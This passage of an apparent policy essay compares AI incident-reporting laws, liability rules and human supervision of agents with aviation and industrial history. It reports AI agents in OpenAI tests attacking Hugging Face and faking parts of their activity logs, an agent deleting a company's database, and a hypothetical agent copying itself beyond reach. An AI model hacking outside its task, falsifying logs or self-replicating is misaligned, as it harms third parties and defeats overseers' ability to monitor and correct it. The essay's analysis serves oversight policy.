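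| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly summary from 2028 | Reports are confidential |

The main weakness of the state laws is their definition of an incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a California official said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

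New York's law will probably have the same gap. The Assembly's version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, covers the theft or loss of control of a model only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other incidents it covers are those in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens during a test meant to provoke it. Lawyers could argue that OpenAI's agents fit this category, because they faked parts of their activity logs and their test was about hacking, not deception. A similar definition in aviation would have left the United crew's near miss in 1974 unreported.

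Confidential reports can still help others avoid accidents. Aviation keeps names secret but publishes individual accounts that other pilots can learn from. New York will publish only "anonymized and aggregated information", under the law's *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026). California lets legislators and the governor see the reports, although companies may remove trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). TWA's pilots could not have learned about the mountain from a yearly total. Companies could learn more from short accounts of what an agent was doing, what permissions it had and what stopped it.

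Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States would not each have to learn on their own, but developers would still not see one another's reports.

Enforcement is only beginning. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York opened registration in November, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's Assembly bill sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the yearly revenue that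 makes a developer "large". In Europe, similar reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, will have little effect until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

Air accident investigators can legally demand wreckage and recordings, but no country has an equivalent for AI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate the OpenAI attack because the company gave them access. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, well before that period began. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why the company failed to stop them.

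### Liability without fault

Before about 1910, an injured American worker usually had to prove that the employer had been negligent to get compensation. The worker could still lose if a colleague had caused the accident or if the job was known to be dangerous. Under workers' compensation, which most states adopted over the following decade, the employer pays for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault. In return, payments are limited and workers generally give up the right to sue. Insurers charge many firms more if their workers have more accidents, which gives those firms a reason to prevent accidents.

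The effect on deaths depended on the industry. James Chelius (1976), in *Liability for Industrial Accidents*, found fewer deaths from machinery after states made the change. But Price Fishback (1987), in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, found that deaths in coal mines rose. Factory owners could put guards on machines, but coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms where managers could hardly supervise them, and they were paid by the amount of coal they dug. Better compensation may have made miners more willing to take risks, while mine owners found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them.

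Moore and Viscusi (1990) estimated in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* that American deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher without the modern workers' compensation system. The estimated effect is large, but it comes from a statistical model and is less certain than an experimental result.

The coal mines suggest that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. When PocketOS lost its database, that was probably Railway, which prevented a repetition by extending an existing delay. The model's maker could have reduced the risk for many more customers, but with less certainty. Making only the user pay would repeat the mistake of the mines, because users can't inspect the model or redesign the hosting service.

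Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to carry insurance and pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. But nobody can collect damages larger than a company's wealth. Suppose a company with $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million, or 1% of that. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk. Courts would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such estimates.

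Europe already has a limited form of liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured person must show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers the loss of personal data but not of data used for professional purposes, so it might help someone whose agent deleted family photographs but not a business in PocketOS's position. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In New York, the Assembly bill leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives victims no new right to sue.

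### Human supervision

Many rules for automated systems rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly cannot do this job, since they tend to defer to the computer when it is wrong and often overrule it when it is right. He also argues that the promise of supervision makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and then blame the supervisor for failures that the supervisor had little power to prevent.

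Experiments support his point about ability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to monitor a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that pointed out most of the events needing a response but missed a few. These students responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events the aid missed, compared with 97 per cent for students who watched the same instruments without an aid. The participants were not pilots, but the experienced Therac-25 operator also trusted a machine that had always seemed safe.

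Agents make supervision harder because they ask for approval so often. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 would do serious harm. Its supervisor would see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Supervision should work better if the agent asks only before irreversible actions, because the supervisor would have far fewer requests to read.

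Human judgment has also prevented disasters. In 1979 and 1980, people checked false computer warnings of a Soviet attack and did not launch missiles. They had a strong reason to doubt the warnings and could compare them with other evidence, such as radar. By contrast, a user who approves an agent's command often has only the agent's own description of what the command will do.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must confirm a match.

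These last two requirements may achieve less than lawmakers hope. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that pairs of people made about as many mistakes with an automated aid as individuals did. Warning people about their bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned supervision works, and seek public approval before adopting it. Companies could also test their supervisors by occasionally adding to an agent's requests a command that looks harmful but is safe to run, and counting how often staff approve it. Article 14 requires effective supervision but does not specify a test like this.

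Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the Act, and that the duties on supervision are unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the European Union has only postponed the law's excessive demands without removing them. The delay could still be useful if companies used it to find out which kinds of supervision work. In any case, Article 14 would not cover most coding agents, because work such as repairing a car rental company's software is not on the law's list of high-risk uses.

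### The Morris worm and accidents as warnings

On 2 November 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to measure the size of the network, but an error made it spread so aggressively that infected machines stopped working. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. A Cornell commission concluded that Morris probably had not intended the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

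Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the program apart overnight and shared what they found. They succeeded partly because some of them happened to know one another's phone numbers. Five weeks later, officials announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how slowly CERT grew. It began with four part-time workers, and when the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no such team. The main obstacle was that companies and governments were reluctant to trust strangers with information about their weaknesses.

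A response team can limit the damage from an accident by passing a warning from the first victim to the next, though it can't prevent the first accident. Nobody could pass such a warning to TWA's pilots in 1974. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm CERT prevented, but the improvised response of 1988 shows why a permanent team would be useful. AI has no comparable body. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing that another company's AI agents were responsible.

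The Foundation for American Innovation argues, more controversially, that society should treat early accidents as a gift. The Morris worm did limited damage, its cause was easy to discover, and it prompted people to prepare for deliberate attacks. In the foundation's view, the attack on Hugging Face could do the same for AI, and banning whole categories of experiments would slow progress without making anyone safer. The foundation also argues that Perrow overlooked a choice society may make, which is to accept an occasional accident because redesigning the technology would be worse.

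That choice is reasonable when the losses are small and the people who bear them have some say. Early accidents are worth studying because they teach things nobody would learn otherwise. But the article is too quick to call the OpenAI attack a normal accident. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, before the attack, so it may have had a warning it could have acted on.

People may also fail to learn from a small accident. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse did little damage, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island what it had shown. AECL treated one Therac-25 injury after another as a separate hardware problem or denied that its machine could have caused it. The people who received these warnings had reasons not to believe them, even though the warnings were clear enough.

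The most serious objection is that some accidents cannot be undone. Victims of the Morris worm could clean their computers and reconnect them. If an agent helped release a dangerous virus, or copied itself to computers that nobody could find, people might have no chance to apply what they learned from the first accident. Small, recoverable accidents would not rule this out, just as small blackouts are weak evidence of how likely a very large one is.

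The case for learning from accidents is strongest when people have made sure beforehand that they can recover. An agent's owner can learn almost as much when it deletes a copy of a database as when it deletes the original.
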